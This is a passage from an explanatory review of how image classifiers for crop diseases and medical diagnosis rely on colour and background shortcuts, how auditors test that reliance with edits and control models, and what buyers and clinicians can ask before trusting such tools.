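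| 2 | The output changes when the auditor changes only the colour | This classifier responds to the edit |
| 3 | The change is larger than with a control edit and in a control model | The response goes beyond artefacts and beyond how such networks normally react |
| 4 | Performance falls on real images where the correlation is broken | The classifier does worse on those images, for whatever reason |

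A study of skin images shows the limits of step 1. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, covered each lesion with a black box that usually hid at least about 70% of the image, then trained and tested networks on what remained. The networks still separated melanomas from harmless lesions much better than chance, whereas networks given completely black images scored an AUROC of 50.

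The visible skin, or objects on it, must therefore have contained cues, unless the size of the boxes was itself a cue, since the team used larger ones for very large lesions. As with the eight-pixel test on PlantVillage, however, a network trained on whole images might ignore the cues in the skin or objects.

Attribution maps are most useful between steps 1 and 2, where they suggest which part of the image to edit. They can also lead the auditor to return to step 1, as when maps of aeroplane photographs highlighted blue borders that nobody had suspected. The auditor still needs to carry out step 2. When Mohammad and Younis compared networks with different degrees of reliance on a planted cue, the flip rate varied by 0.27, while Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and a third mapping method varied by 0.05 at most. The auditor should therefore test any cue in the data, even if the map is blank there.

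Looking inside the network also suggests hypotheses, but the face networks in the OSCAR study showed that a network can encode a cue without relying on it much. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) tests reliance by changing the internal values and checking whether the output changes. Conditional independence tests on unedited photographs also measure associations, so they can't replace step 2.

Step 3 is necessary because networks without the shortcut also respond to colour. Penzel and Denzler trained three networks to tell cats from dogs, two of them on photographs in which fur colour matched the label. When they gradually darkened the fur in a photograph of a dog, the average change per step was 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the networks with the shortcut and 0.0099 for the one without. All three results were statistically significant, but only the predictions of the networks with the shortcut switched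 between "dog" and "cat".

A control model's outputs may also vary on a different scale. Rahman and colleagues compared melanoma classifiers with a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. Its largest response to their edits was about 2% of the melanoma classifiers' typical response, but its logits hardly varied from one image to another. When the team divided each network's response by the standard deviation of its logits on real images, the figure rose to 47%.

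They then trained 17 more networks on shuffled labels. In 13% of the tests on these networks, an edit caused a statistically significant rise in the output, although the networks couldn't have learned anything about melanoma. The average response to the edit that increased pigmentation was still much larger in the melanoma classifiers (1.01 standard deviations) than in the networks with shuffled labels (0.23).

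Even a strong result at step 3 doesn't show that the colour is spurious, because a classifier should also respond to real symptoms. Mohammad and Younis leave this question open for their unaltered ship photographs, since some types of ship have distinctive hulls. For leaves and moles, the answer comes from the domain expert's initial list of legitimate colours.

The size of the fall at step 4 depends on how the new images break the correlation. The cat and dog networks were tested on real photographs that Penzel and Denzler had sorted by fur colour:

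| Training photographs | Dark cats, light dogs | Ordinary mixture | Light cats, dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark cats, light dogs | 93.9% | 69.4% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary mixture | 92.5% | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 48.5% | 70.9% | 92.8% |

Accuracy fell by more than 20 points when fur colour stopped being informative, and it fell to slightly below chance when the pattern was reversed. The skin classifiers trained on images with patches lost 4 to 8 points on test images without patches. The archive had no malignant lesions with patches, so no test set of real images could reverse that pattern.

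Specificity can also be lower on real images without patches for other reasons. Nauta and colleagues' original classifier had a specificity of 0.999 on benign images with patches and 0.537 on those without, a difference of 46 points. Painting out the patches lowered specificity by only 21 points. Most of the remaining 25-point difference is probably because the lesions photographed with patches were easier to recognise as harmless, which would make sense if they were children's moles. Comparing only the real images would have made the patches' effect seem more than twice as large as it was.

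If no images break the correlation, the auditor has to stop at step 3 and limit the claim. The insertion test supports a warning that the skin classifier would miss many cancers photographed beside a coloured patch, but it doesn't show how often such photographs would occur in a clinic.

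## What the findings mean for trust in crop classifiers

Farmers use crop classifiers in phone apps, drone surveys and systems that control irrigation or treatment, according to Charles Darwin University's *Rooting out plant diseases*. Developers often train the classifiers on tidy photographs of single leaves or on drone images of one field, but users then apply them under different light, over different soil and with a different camera. *Bridging the Domain Gap* (Abraham, Adeniyi and colleagues, 2026) describes models that do well on benchmarks but fail on farms in southwestern Nigeria during the harmattan, a season of dust and glare.

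A colour shortcut could cause such a failure, but so could blurred photographs or an unfamiliar stage of the disease. A buyer needs to know how far performance falls and whether the classifier depends on a colour that will differ on the buyer's farm.

### How far scores fall outside the laboratory

*Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues, 2026) and *TinyCNN* (Ho-Lam and Nguyen, 2026) trained networks on PlantVillage and tested them on PlantDoc, a collection of 2,569 photographs, most with cluttered, natural backgrounds. *AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) combined public datasets into laboratory and field sets covering 65 crop-disease pairs. *GreenAid*, which describes a disease-detection system, cites a smaller fall for an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined.

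Two of these papers report F1, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are right) with sensitivity S:

- F1 = 2 × P × S / (P + S)

They calculate it for each class and average the results, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

| Study and network | Measure | Laboratory images | Field images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nalwanga and colleagues, ResNet-18 | F1 | 98.9% | 11.5% |
| Ho-Lam and Nguyen, MobileNetV2 | Accuracy | 99.8% | 28.6% |
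| Mooraj and colleagues, ResNet-50 | F1 | 96.7% | 4.3% |
| Mooraj and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (handles images and text) | F1 | 94.1% | 24.6% |
| Ensemble cited in *GreenAid* | Accuracy | 99.7% | 83% on FieldPlant, 60% on PlantDoc |

These percentages don't predict the result on a particular farm. Ho-Lam and Nguyen tested only 252 field photographs, so their 28.6% has a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 34%. PlantDoc also represents field conditions imperfectly. *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (2026) reports that most of its images came from the internet and are of poor quality, and that many have watermarks. In the collection by Mooraj and colleagues, some classes come mostly from one kind of source, and a network can hardly learn a disease from laboratory photographs if its class contains few of them.

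The number of classes also matters when judging accuracy. *PotatoGuardNet* reports 72.5% accuracy on PlantDoc for a potato model trained only on PlantVillage. But PlantVillage has three potato classes, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Suitable field photographs seem to help a classifier more than a larger training set does. When Mooraj and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on both kinds of image, it scored 70% in the field, compared with 73% when they trained it on field images alone. Nalwanga and colleagues pooled six datasets from three continents, which raised the F1 on PlantDoc from 11.5% to 37.9%. They describe this as a partial recovery across regions, but the pool included PlantDoc's own training photographs, and a network trained on those alone scored 57.4%. PlantDoc made up about 1.5% of the 167,427 images. A large, international training set is therefore weak evidence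 that a classifier will work on a farm that contributed few or no photographs to it.

A high score from a single field is just as suspect. Dabo, Linardi and Paris (2026), in *Rethinking HyperSpectral Image Classification (HSIC) Benchmark with Explainability (xAI)*, tested networks that map crops and land cover from aerial images, classifying each pixel from the patch around it. Assigning pixels to the training and test sets at random makes patches in the two sets overlap. On one standard scene, five networks scored 95% to 100% with random splits, but 39% to 65% when the training and test areas were kept apart.

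Near-duplicates of training photographs can inflate a classifier's score in the same way. In *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026), a leaf classifier correctly classified all 800 near-duplicates of its training images.

### How much of the fall comes from the background

Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, tried to measure this with three collections of rice leaf images, one from a studio with white backgrounds and two from fields. Networks had an average F1 of 0.72 on new images from their own collection and 0.44 on images from another. The real loss is probably larger, because the tests on another collection included only the two or three classes that both collections shared. If those classes were balanced, random guessing would also average about 0.44 on these tests.

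Paul then blacked out everything except the leaf in both training and test images. The cross-collection F1 rose by 0.066 on average, but the gain narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062) and varied a lot between pairs of collections. Random flips, rotations and colour changes during training raised F1 by 0.070, with much stronger statistical support. The background may therefore explain part of the loss, but blacking it out does not remove the colour of the light on the leaf.

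Other results are more favourable to removing the background. *Advancing plant disease classification using an attention-based CNN*, a study of maize and potato, reports its best cross-dataset accuracy, an average of 82.9%, from training on images without backgrounds.

Ho-Lam and Nguyen conclude from their Grad-CAM maps that the background caused the fall in their own study. In the PlantDoc photographs they display, more than 80% of the attribution lies outside the leaf, even for some correct answers. However, they don't compare this figure with the share of the image area outside the leaf or with a control model. The cluttered backgrounds were also new to the network, and the watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues showed that unfamiliar objects can attract attribution even when the network has learned no shortcut. Paul found no reliable difference in attribution near the image border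 between six correct and six incorrect predictions, but a sample that small could reveal only a very large difference.

### Brightness and date in cauliflower harvest models

Drone images can contain cues that cover the crop as well as the soil. *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances* (Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues, 2023) examines two models that predict from overhead images whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. The base model, a ResNet18, is 72% accurate. The adjusted model starts from the same network but uses groups of similar attribution maps to reverse answers that seem unreliable, which raised its accuracy to 88%.

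The team tested whether each model's output depended on eight named features. A plain correlation would have been misleading, because more plants are ready at later dates and any good model will call more of them ready. The team therefore used conditional independence tests, which compare plants that have the same true label. If Ŷ is the model's output, X the feature and Y the true label, the hypothesis under test is:

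- P(Ŷ | X, Y) = P(Ŷ | Y)

This means that once the true label is known, the feature gives no further information about the model's answer. Suppose a drone photographs 100 plants early in the season, of which 20 are ready, and 100 late, of which 80 are ready. The table shows the share of plants that each of two invented models calls "ready".

| Model | All plants, early | All plants, late | Unready plants, early | Unready plants, late |
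|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the date | 26% | 74% | 10% | 10% |
| Uses the date | 20% | 84% | 5% | 40% |

Both models classify more plants as ready late in the season. The last two columns show that only the model that uses the date classifies unready plants differently on the two occasions.

Penzel and colleagues used three such tests. One estimates conditional mutual information, which is zero if the feature and the output are independent among plants with the same label. The other two use kernels, functions that help detect both curved and straight-line relationships. Software shuffles the data many times to find how large each statistic gets by chance.

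| Feature | Base model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter of the cauliflower head | Used | Used |
| Average image brightness | Used | Used |
| Recording date | Used | Not detected |
| Plot, row, column, plant diameter, amount of weeds | Not detected | Not detected |

As a control, the team tested a ResNet18 trained only on everyday photographs, and its output depended on none of the eight features.

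Farmers judge readiness by head size, so both models should respond to it. Their apparent response to brightness is a problem. Among unready plants, both models gave higher readiness scores when the average pixel value exceeded about 70, although the difference was smaller in the adjusted model. If brightness causes the higher scores, a grower who relied on images from a flight in bright sunshine might harvest too early.

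An attribution map could not have shown any of this. Overall tint or brightness is hard to see in a map, and the date is not in the image. Leaves often cover the head, and when a map highlights those leaves, a reader can't tell whether the classifier is responding to head size or to sunlight.

However, "used" is too strong a word for these results. Readiness has only two values in the tests, but a cauliflower head grows continuously. Among unready plants, the later ones probably have larger heads, so a model that responded only to head size could appear to use the date, or the reverse. Brightness and date were also related, probably through the weather. The auditor could isolate the effect of brightness by brightening and darkening the same photographs and measuring how the scores change.

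Having only 194 test images also limits the findings. An even split across four dates and two labels would put about 24 images in each group. If a model called roughly 30% of the plants in such groups ready, two dates would have to differ by about 34 percentage points to reach p < 0.01. The tests used the models' scores and all four dates together, so they could probably detect somewhat smaller effects.

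That is enough to find a strong dependence, but not to show that a model ignores weeds or plot number. It also doesn't prove that the adjusted model depends less on the date than the base model, because very similar effects can give one significant and one non-significant result. All the images show one field over less than two weeks, so they provide no evidence about other soils or seasons.

### PlantVillage leaves and backgrounds tested separately

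Noyan's eight-pixel test showed that PlantVillage backgrounds can predict the disease. In *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) tried to stop a network from using these backgrounds. They trained it on 15 PlantVillage classes, then trained it further on equal numbers of original photographs, leaves on black and leaves on blurred random noise. The noise is a form of background randomisation, which puts every class on random backgrounds to make the background a less reliable cue. They tested the repaired network on 3,109 images in three versions.

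| Test images | Accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.97% | 99.0% |
| Leaf only | 96.62% | 96.4% |
| Background only | 23.58% | 25.9% |

Molhi and colleagues compare the network's 23.58% accuracy with random guessing, which would be right 6.7% of the time. A stricter baseline is to always guess the largest class, tomato yellow leaf curl virus, which would be right 15.5% of the time. The network still scored 8 points higher. Always guessing that class would also give an average F1 of less than 2%, so the network must have recognised something in the background-only images.

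The network may have classified the background-only images using something other than the background. The team made the masks by keeping pixels within a fixed range of hue, saturation and brightness. Brown or yellow parts of a leaf can fall outside that range, which removes them from the leaf-only image and leaves them in the background-only image. Molhi and colleagues acknowledge that removing the leaf can also leave a hole with the same outline. That outline may reveal the crop, and if the network recognises a potato leaf, it has only three of the 15 classes left to choose from.

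More seriously, the study reports results in all three conditions only for the repaired network. Before the repair, the network scored about 99% on original photographs, but the study does not give its leaf-only and background-only scores, so there is no evidence that the repair reduced its dependence on the background. The repaired network had also trained on leaves against black, which partly explains its high leaf-only score. A more direct test would put the same leaves on backgrounds from other classes and compare the network's classifications before and after the repair.

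Molhi and colleagues summarise their results with a background bias coefficient (BBC):

- BBC = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on backgrounds) / accuracy on originals = (98.97 − 23.58) / 98.97 = 0.762

They conclude that about 76.2% of the network's predictive ability comes from the leaf. But accuracy can't be divided into shares this way, because the leaf and the background can support the same answer. The network kept 97.6% of its original accuracy with the leaf alone and 23.8% with the background alone, which adds up to 121.4%. The BBC also isn't corrected for guessing. A network that learned nothing from backgrounds, and named the largest class whenever the leaf was missing, would have a BBC of 0.84 instead of 1.

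The coefficient can even miss a shortcut entirely. A network could first detect whether the picture contains a leaf, then classify the disease by the colour of the table. On pictures without a leaf, it would do no better than guessing, so its BBC would be excellent even though every diagnosis depended on the table.

Background randomisation is still a sensible repair. It lowered accuracy on the original photographs by only 0.16 points, and it gives the network examples in which the background is uninformative. Real soil, mulch and tables would be more useful backgrounds than blurred noise, if the developer assigns them at random to every class, including healthy leaves. To deal with an overall tint, the developer also has to vary the colour balance of whole photographs during training, within limits that keep the symptoms recognisable.

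### White backgrounds behind diseased oranges

In *Addressing Background Bias in Explainable Orange Fruit Disease Classification Using Deep Learning*, Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 1,090 photographs of healthy oranges and oranges with one of three diseases. Many of the network's LIME attribution maps highlighted the background, so the team cut out each orange, placed it on white and retrained the network.

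| Measure | Original backgrounds | White backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| LIME maps focused on the background | 62.2% | 7.7% |
| Accuracy on test images | 98.21% | 98.45% |

The gain in accuracy equals a quarter of one image in the 98-image test set, and the team found no statistically significant difference in cross-validation. As with stain normalisation, similar accuracy after retraining doesn't show whether the first network used the original backgrounds. Testing that network on the white-background images without retraining could have shown whether it did.

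The large change in the maps is also hard to interpret. A plain white background will rarely appear important if LIME fills hidden segments with their own average colour. The team reports inspecting 600 maps of images from the held-out test set, but that set has only 98 images. Many maps must therefore show the same photographs, and the percentages are based on far fewer than 600 independent cases.

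The photographs of citrus greening, one of the three diseases, all had a black background, while the other classes had more varied backgrounds. Black was therefore a potential cue for greening, yet this class had comparatively few background-focused maps even before the repair. Ullah and colleagues think the uniform background caused less distraction. LIME may also have been unable to detect the cue because it replaced black with black. An auditor should have been especially suspicious of this class, however good its maps looked.

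White backgrounds can introduce new cues. Ullah and colleagues checked every cut-out and found faults in 7.1%, mostly small remnants of the old background. An auditor should count these faults separately for each disease, because a classifier could learn to use remnants that occur mainly in one class as a shortcut. The user's photographs would also need the same processing as the training images.

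### A grape-disease detector tested on other crops

In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, Wang (2026) used a control that agronomists could easily copy. Wang trained a detector, a network that draws boxes around signs of disease, on 3,288 grape images covering six diseases, then tested it on 5,156 photographs of cassava, maize and tomato. These crops can't have grape diseases, so every box was a false alarm, and no expert had to check the answers.

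The detector found a grape disease in 71.7% of the photographs. It labelled 65.7% of its 12,221 boxes as mosaic virus, although only 4.9% of the boxes in the training data were mosaic virus, the fewest of any disease. In 1,408 photographs its confidence in mosaic virus was above 0.5, so a moderately stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. The ordinary test did not reveal the problem, because mosaic virus had the highest score of the six diseases.

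The size of the largest green area had almost no correlation with false mosaic labels (−0.09), so Wang withdrew the initial suggestion that a large green area triggered them.

Wang next examined the size of the boxes in the training data as a possible cause of the false alarms. Annotators had mostly drawn them around whole leaves for mosaic virus and around smaller areas for the other diseases. Shrinking the mosaic boxes and retraining cut the false alarms for mosaic virus by 66%. But when Wang enlarged the boxes for black rot to a similar size, there were no false alarms for black rot. Box size therefore affected the number of false alarms but didn't explain why they were mostly for mosaic virus, and the underlying cue remains unknown.

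The overall alarm rate partly reflects other problems, since the training data contained almost no healthy plants and the new photographs differed in more than the crop. An agronomist can adapt the test to colour by taking leaves from a crop that can't have the disease and photographing each one on both a brown and a grey table. If the alarm rate is much higher on the brown table, symptoms of the disease can't be the reason. Some classifiers always output one of their diseases, so for those the agronomist can compare which disease they output on each table and with what confidence.

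### What to ask for before using a crop classifier

A buyer should ask the supplier for results from farms that contributed no training images, including the sensitivity and specificity for each disease. The supplier should also explain how it separated training and test images by plant, field and date, and how it removed duplicates. A table of camera, site, date and background for each disease would show whether an obvious colour cue was available. If the supplier claims to have repaired a shortcut, the buyer needs results from the same intervention test before and after the repair, since attribution maps alone are not enough.

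The buyer should then test the classifier locally with the phones or drones that staff will use. A plant pathologist should identify the diseases without seeing the classifier's answers. Staff should also photograph some leaves against both soil and a plain sheet, and in both sun and shade. These pairs work as an intervention test without image editing, as long as the leaf, angle and distance stay the same. Two photographs taken in identical conditions show how much the classifier's answers vary without such changes.

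Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a classifier catches 18 of 20 diseased leaves, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 83% and 94%. Both ranges assume independent cases, so ten photographs of one plant don't count as ten.

| Finding | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The only results come from laboratory images or from the field that supplied the training data | Retest locally before acting on any answer |
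| Maps highlight the background, but nobody has changed it | Retest with different backgrounds |
| Answers change with the background but are reliable on one standard sheet | Restrict use to that sheet, and test the sheet with every disease |
| Scores rise with brightness, as in the cauliflower models | Restrict use to light conditions that passed a local test |
| A harmless colour change often turns "diseased" into "healthy" | Reject the classifier for diagnosis until the supplier repairs and retests it |
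| The classifier confidently reports a disease on crops that can't have it | Restrict it to the intended crop, and retest it there on healthy plants |
| Sensitivity or specificity in the local test is too low for the task | Reject the classifier for that task, whatever the cause |

The lowest acceptable score on a local test depends on what happens after an alarm. Many false alarms are acceptable if a person then checks the plant, but not if the tool controls a sprayer. Missed disease is a separate risk, because a farmer who trusts a "healthy" result may stop looking. Changes in the phone, drone camera, crop variety or seasonal light are reasons to repeat the test.

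## What the findings mean for trust in medical classifiers

A farmer can easily photograph the same diseased leaf on two different tables, but a dermatologist has few melanomas to test with. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that PROVE-AI, a prospective study of a melanoma classifier, found 95 melanomas among 603 lesions from 435 patients. If only a handful of those 95 had ink or a plaster beside them, the study could provide little evidence of how such objects affect the classifier. Medical auditors therefore rely heavily on edited and generated images.

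### Five skin classifiers and two dermatologists

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit of this kind in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, which a journal published in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*. They examined five classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless lesions that look like it.

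| Classifier | Origin | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier | Dermoscopic and ordinary photographs |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic; Europe approved a later version | Ordinary photographs |
| Scanoma | Phone app | Unpublished |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Phone app | Unpublished |
| SIIM-ISIC | Imitation of a competition winner | Dermoscopic photographs of light skin |

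Dermoscopic photographs are taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on clinic photographs from Stanford that were new to all of them.

For each classifier, the team trained one image generator on dermoscopic photographs and another on ordinary ones. Each generator turns a real photograph into two realistic counterfactual images, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. Changes that the generator makes to every picture should appear in both images, so comparing the two helps separate those changes from the ones that affect the classifier's output. The team also modified an existing method so that the generators learned to change only properties that affect this output.

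After removing pairs with visible artefacts and pairs that failed to cross the classifier's threshold, two dermatologists judged the rest independently, blind and in random order. They first said which image looked more like a melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. Across thousands of images, these were some of the patterns:

| Change in the image | Effect on the classifiers |
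|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| Darker surrounding skin in ordinary photographs | More malignant for all five |
| Pinker dermoscopic image | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma |
| More pronounced skin grooves | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| More hair in dermoscopic images | Usually more benign |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and doctors also treat dark pigment as a warning sign. The team found no dermatological literature establishing the background properties as signs doctors commonly use. Some could still be informative, since grooves and hair can indicate where on the body a lesion is. Using colour balance is harder to defend because the pink tone often covered the whole image, as a change of lighting would. It also shifted two classifiers' predictions in opposite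 directions, so at least one of them must be wrong to use it.

Pinkness was also the only property the team could test by editing the photographs directly. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic photographs and recorded each classifier's output. The outputs changed in the same directions as they had with the generated images, and the largest change was in DeepDerm's output, which fell by 0.17. This was an intervention test, but it had no control model.

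DeGrave and colleagues argue that attribution maps would probably have missed most of this. A map works best when a property occupies its own region of the image, but many dermatological signs overlap in one place (several shades of brown and an irregular pigment network, for example) or spread over the whole photograph. This is their judgement, and they did not measure how often maps fail.

### Weaknesses of generated images as evidence

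A generator can change two properties together when they look alike. Darker surrounding skin could represent a patient with darker skin or a badly lit photograph, and DeGrave and colleagues say they can't tell which from their images. Either would be a problem, because even a classifier sensitive only to exposure could treat patients with dark skin differently, as many cameras reproduce light skin more faithfully than dark skin.

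How often a property appears in the generated pairs is also a poor measure of how strongly the classifier depends on it. Dermatologists noted a pinkness difference most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, yet the direct colour shift affected DeepDerm more than the other classifiers. The frequency depends on how easily the generator can change the property, how many photographs it applies to, and whether a dermatologist can see and name it. Dermatologists would not record a pattern that strongly affects a classifier but that a person wouldn't recognise.

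Auditors can also learn little from generated images about objects that are rare in the photographs, such as patches, which the team gives as an example. An auditor who relied only on this method could miss the coloured patches that made a classifier overlook most melanomas in the study by Nauta and colleagues.

Pathologists face a similar difficulty in separating stain from tissue structure. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, generated counterfactual images for a classifier that predicts a genetic feature of bowel tumours. Many of the images changed colour in ways that matched differences between medical centres. To measure how much this mattered, the team made two hybrids of each pair, one with the original structure and the new stain, the other with the new structure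 and the original stain. With s for the classifier's score, the contribution of the stain is:

- Stain = ½ × {[s(old structure, new stain) − s(old structure, old stain)] + [s(new structure, new stain) − s(new structure, old stain)]}

The contribution of structure has the same form, and the two add up to the whole change. When the team pushed images towards the genetic feature, the median score rose by 8.9, with median contributions of 7.4 from structure and 1.1 from stain, so they conclude that structure dominates. A stain effect of 1.1 still matters for a borderline patient, because it would raise a probability of 40% to 67% if the score for the other class stayed fixed. The separation of stain from structure is approximate, because the stain-transfer software can alter structure slightly.

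### Ink, cameras and scanners

Surgical ink is a colour cue that clinics add themselves. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* tested a classifier on 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. The classifier raised more false alarms when the skin was marked, and gradient maps linked these errors to the blue ink. The change in the classifier's scores is better evidence of the ink's effect than the maps, which tend to highlight anything conspicuous. With only 23 melanomas in the test, however, even a classifier that caught them all could plausibly have a true sensitivity as low as 86%.

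A camera can change the colour of every image. Dugonik, Golob and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Digital Image Quality for Improved Skin Cancer Detection*, photographed a chart of 24 known colours and measured the error of each as a distance in CIE Lab, where L is lightness, a runs from green to red, and b from blue to yellow:

- ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

People can see a colour difference above about 1. Under dermatoscope lighting, two Canon cameras had average errors of 16.2 and 19.2, and an iPhone 13 had an average error of 26.5. A professional dermatology camera averaged 20.7, with an error of 46.9 on the chart's dark-skin colour. The team suspects that the camera's manufacturer deliberately alters colours to make brown shades easier to tell apart. Some of the chart's colours are more vivid than anything on skin, so the averages may overstate the problem for real lesions.

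The study compared photographs of one melanoma taken with a phone and a medical camera, and the phone's images were darker. It did not test a classifier, but Rahman and colleagues found that melanoma scores rise as an image darkens, so changing the camera could plausibly change a borderline result.

Scanner effects on diagnosis are better documented in pathology. In *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners*, Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2023) trained a system to find prostate cancer on slides from one scanner, then tested it at three hospitals with other scanners. They set its threshold to catch 98.5% of cancerous slides in a tuning set, but it caught 51.8% at the hospital in Stavanger.

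The AUROC there was high, at 0.976, but AUROC measures only how well the classifier ranks images. If a scanner's colours lower every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same while many cancers drop below the threshold, and a hospital that sees only the AUROC can't detect this failure.

Scanners differ in more than colour. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of prostate MRI in which AUROC fell by 0.05 on average when models were tested on images from another manufacturer or protocol.

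### The same X-ray in six colour schemes

An auditor who changes the colours in an image of a mole or stained tissue has to ask whether the change also altered a real sign of disease. This problem doesn't arise with chest X-rays, which record only one number per pixel, to which software assigns a grey or a colour. Changing the colour scheme leaves the medical content untouched, so it should not change a diagnosis.

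In *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, Vohra, Jiang and Xu (November 2026) tested this on four vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They showed each model 64 chest X-rays in grey and in five colour schemes, asked whether a particular finding was present, and told it to ignore the colours. They collected three answers for every scheme.

These models can give different answers to the same question, so the team asked about the grey image six more times as a control. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, at least one colour scheme changed the majority answer on 29 of the 64 X-rays, while repeating the question in grey changed it on about 4. Claude's answer for the grey image matched the label on 37 X-rays, and colour changed the answer on 17 of those.

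The team's measure compares the variety of answers across all K colour schemes with the variety within each one. If p_k is the distribution of answers for scheme k, p̄ is the average distribution, and H is entropy, which is zero when every answer is the same, then:

- Mutual colormap dependence = H(p̄) − (1/K) × Σ H(p_k)

If a model always answers "yes" in grey and "no" in purple, the measure is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69. If it answers "yes" half the time in both colours, the measure is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, because colour explains none of the variation in its answers. The measure doesn't need correct labels, which is useful because software extracted the labels for these X-rays from radiologists' reports.

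All four models' answers depended on the colour scheme by this measure. Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 54% in grey to between 32% and 41% in colour, mostly because it declined to answer more often. The effect was less consistent in a lighter test that used one answer per scheme and added two other image collections, where recolouring caused more disagreement than repetition in 5 of 12 combinations of model and collection. Repeating the instruction to ignore colour did not reliably help. Newer models were already available by then and may behave differently, but a doctor who pastes a screenshot into any such model has reason to use the standard grey display.

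### Chest X-rays with the lungs hidden

Background cues are a problem in X-rays too. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise five heart and lung conditions on 93,203 chest X-rays from a single Spanish collection, PadChest. One network was given whole images. Others were given only the lungs, or everything except the lungs, with the images masked along either the lungs' outline or a rectangular box around them. The box matters because an outline still reveals the lungs' shape.

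Each network did well on images masked in the same way as its training images. For effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, every AUROC was at least 0.85. For pneumonia, the network trained on images with a box covering the lungs scored 0.74, while a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60. The network trained on whole images did better with the lungs hidden than with everything else hidden.

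A radiology resident with five years' experience examined a sample of the masked images and identified 2 of the 35 conditions present in those with the lungs masked out. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. The comparison with the network is a little unfair to the resident, who had not trained on thousands of labelled masked images. A network might also learn a real sign that radiologists don't look for.

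Results on whole images from an American collection make that generous explanation less likely. The networks trained with a box over the lungs had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.58, close to guessing. But the AUROC of the network trained on whole images also fell, to between 0.56 and 0.72, and the networks trained on lungs alone did no better overall. Hiding the background during training therefore did not produce a classifier that worked well on images from another source.

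Sourget and colleagues' SHAP maps highlighted some pacemakers, which often accompany an enlarged heart but don't cause it. In images without lungs, the maps highlighted areas near the edge that had no apparent medical meaning. The team adds that such maps may miss noise from a particular scanner, which, like an overall tint, affects the whole image.

Their second task, detecting glaucoma in photographs of the retina, shows how a map can mark the relevant region even when the classifier relies on an irrelevant feature of it. The maps highlighted the optic disc, where doctors look. But when the team slightly enlarged the visible circle around the disc in glaucoma images only, a network trained on discs separated the two classes perfectly. It was responding to the size of the circle, and disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

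### Repairs and the errors they can introduce

If developers know where a cue is, they can train a network to give it no importance. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, did this for the coloured patches beside harmless moles. Their method, CDEP, calculates an importance score β for a chosen group of pixels and adds it to the training penalty:

- Total penalty = classification error + λ × Σ |β(patch) − 0|

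The zero is the importance the developer wants the patch to have, and λ sets how much meeting that target matters compared with getting the diagnosis right. The table shows results on images without patches, averaged over three training runs.

| Training method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary training without the images that had patches | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Penalty on gradients over the patches | 0.75 | 0.46 |
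| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 |

CDEP did best, but only slightly better than leaving out the affected images, and an older method that penalised gradients made performance worse. The team did not report what happens when a patch appears beside a melanoma, the case that matters most for patients. The patches had less importance in their Grad-CAM maps after the repair, but a network trained to produce low importance scores could still use a patch in a way the scores don't capture. Inserting patches into images would test this directly.

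The penalty also depends on marking the right pixels. The software marked areas whose colour differed greatly from typical light skin. On a patient with dark skin, the same rule might mark healthy skin or part of the lesion as a patch and train the network to ignore it. Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong explanations will produce a wrong and biased model.

Colour normalisation needs no list of known objects, but it can remove colours that doctors need. Suppose normal skin has RGB values (0.8, 0.6, 0.5) and inflamed skin (0.8, 0.4, 0.4), and half of a photograph shows inflammation. The image's average is (0.8, 0.5, 0.45). Software that forces this average to match normal skin multiplies green by 1.2 and blue by 1.11, although the difference came from the disease and the lighting needed no correction. The inflamed half becomes (0.8, 0.48, 0.44), so the gap between red and green shrinks by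 a fifth. The normal half turns yellower, with its hue moving from 20° to 40°.

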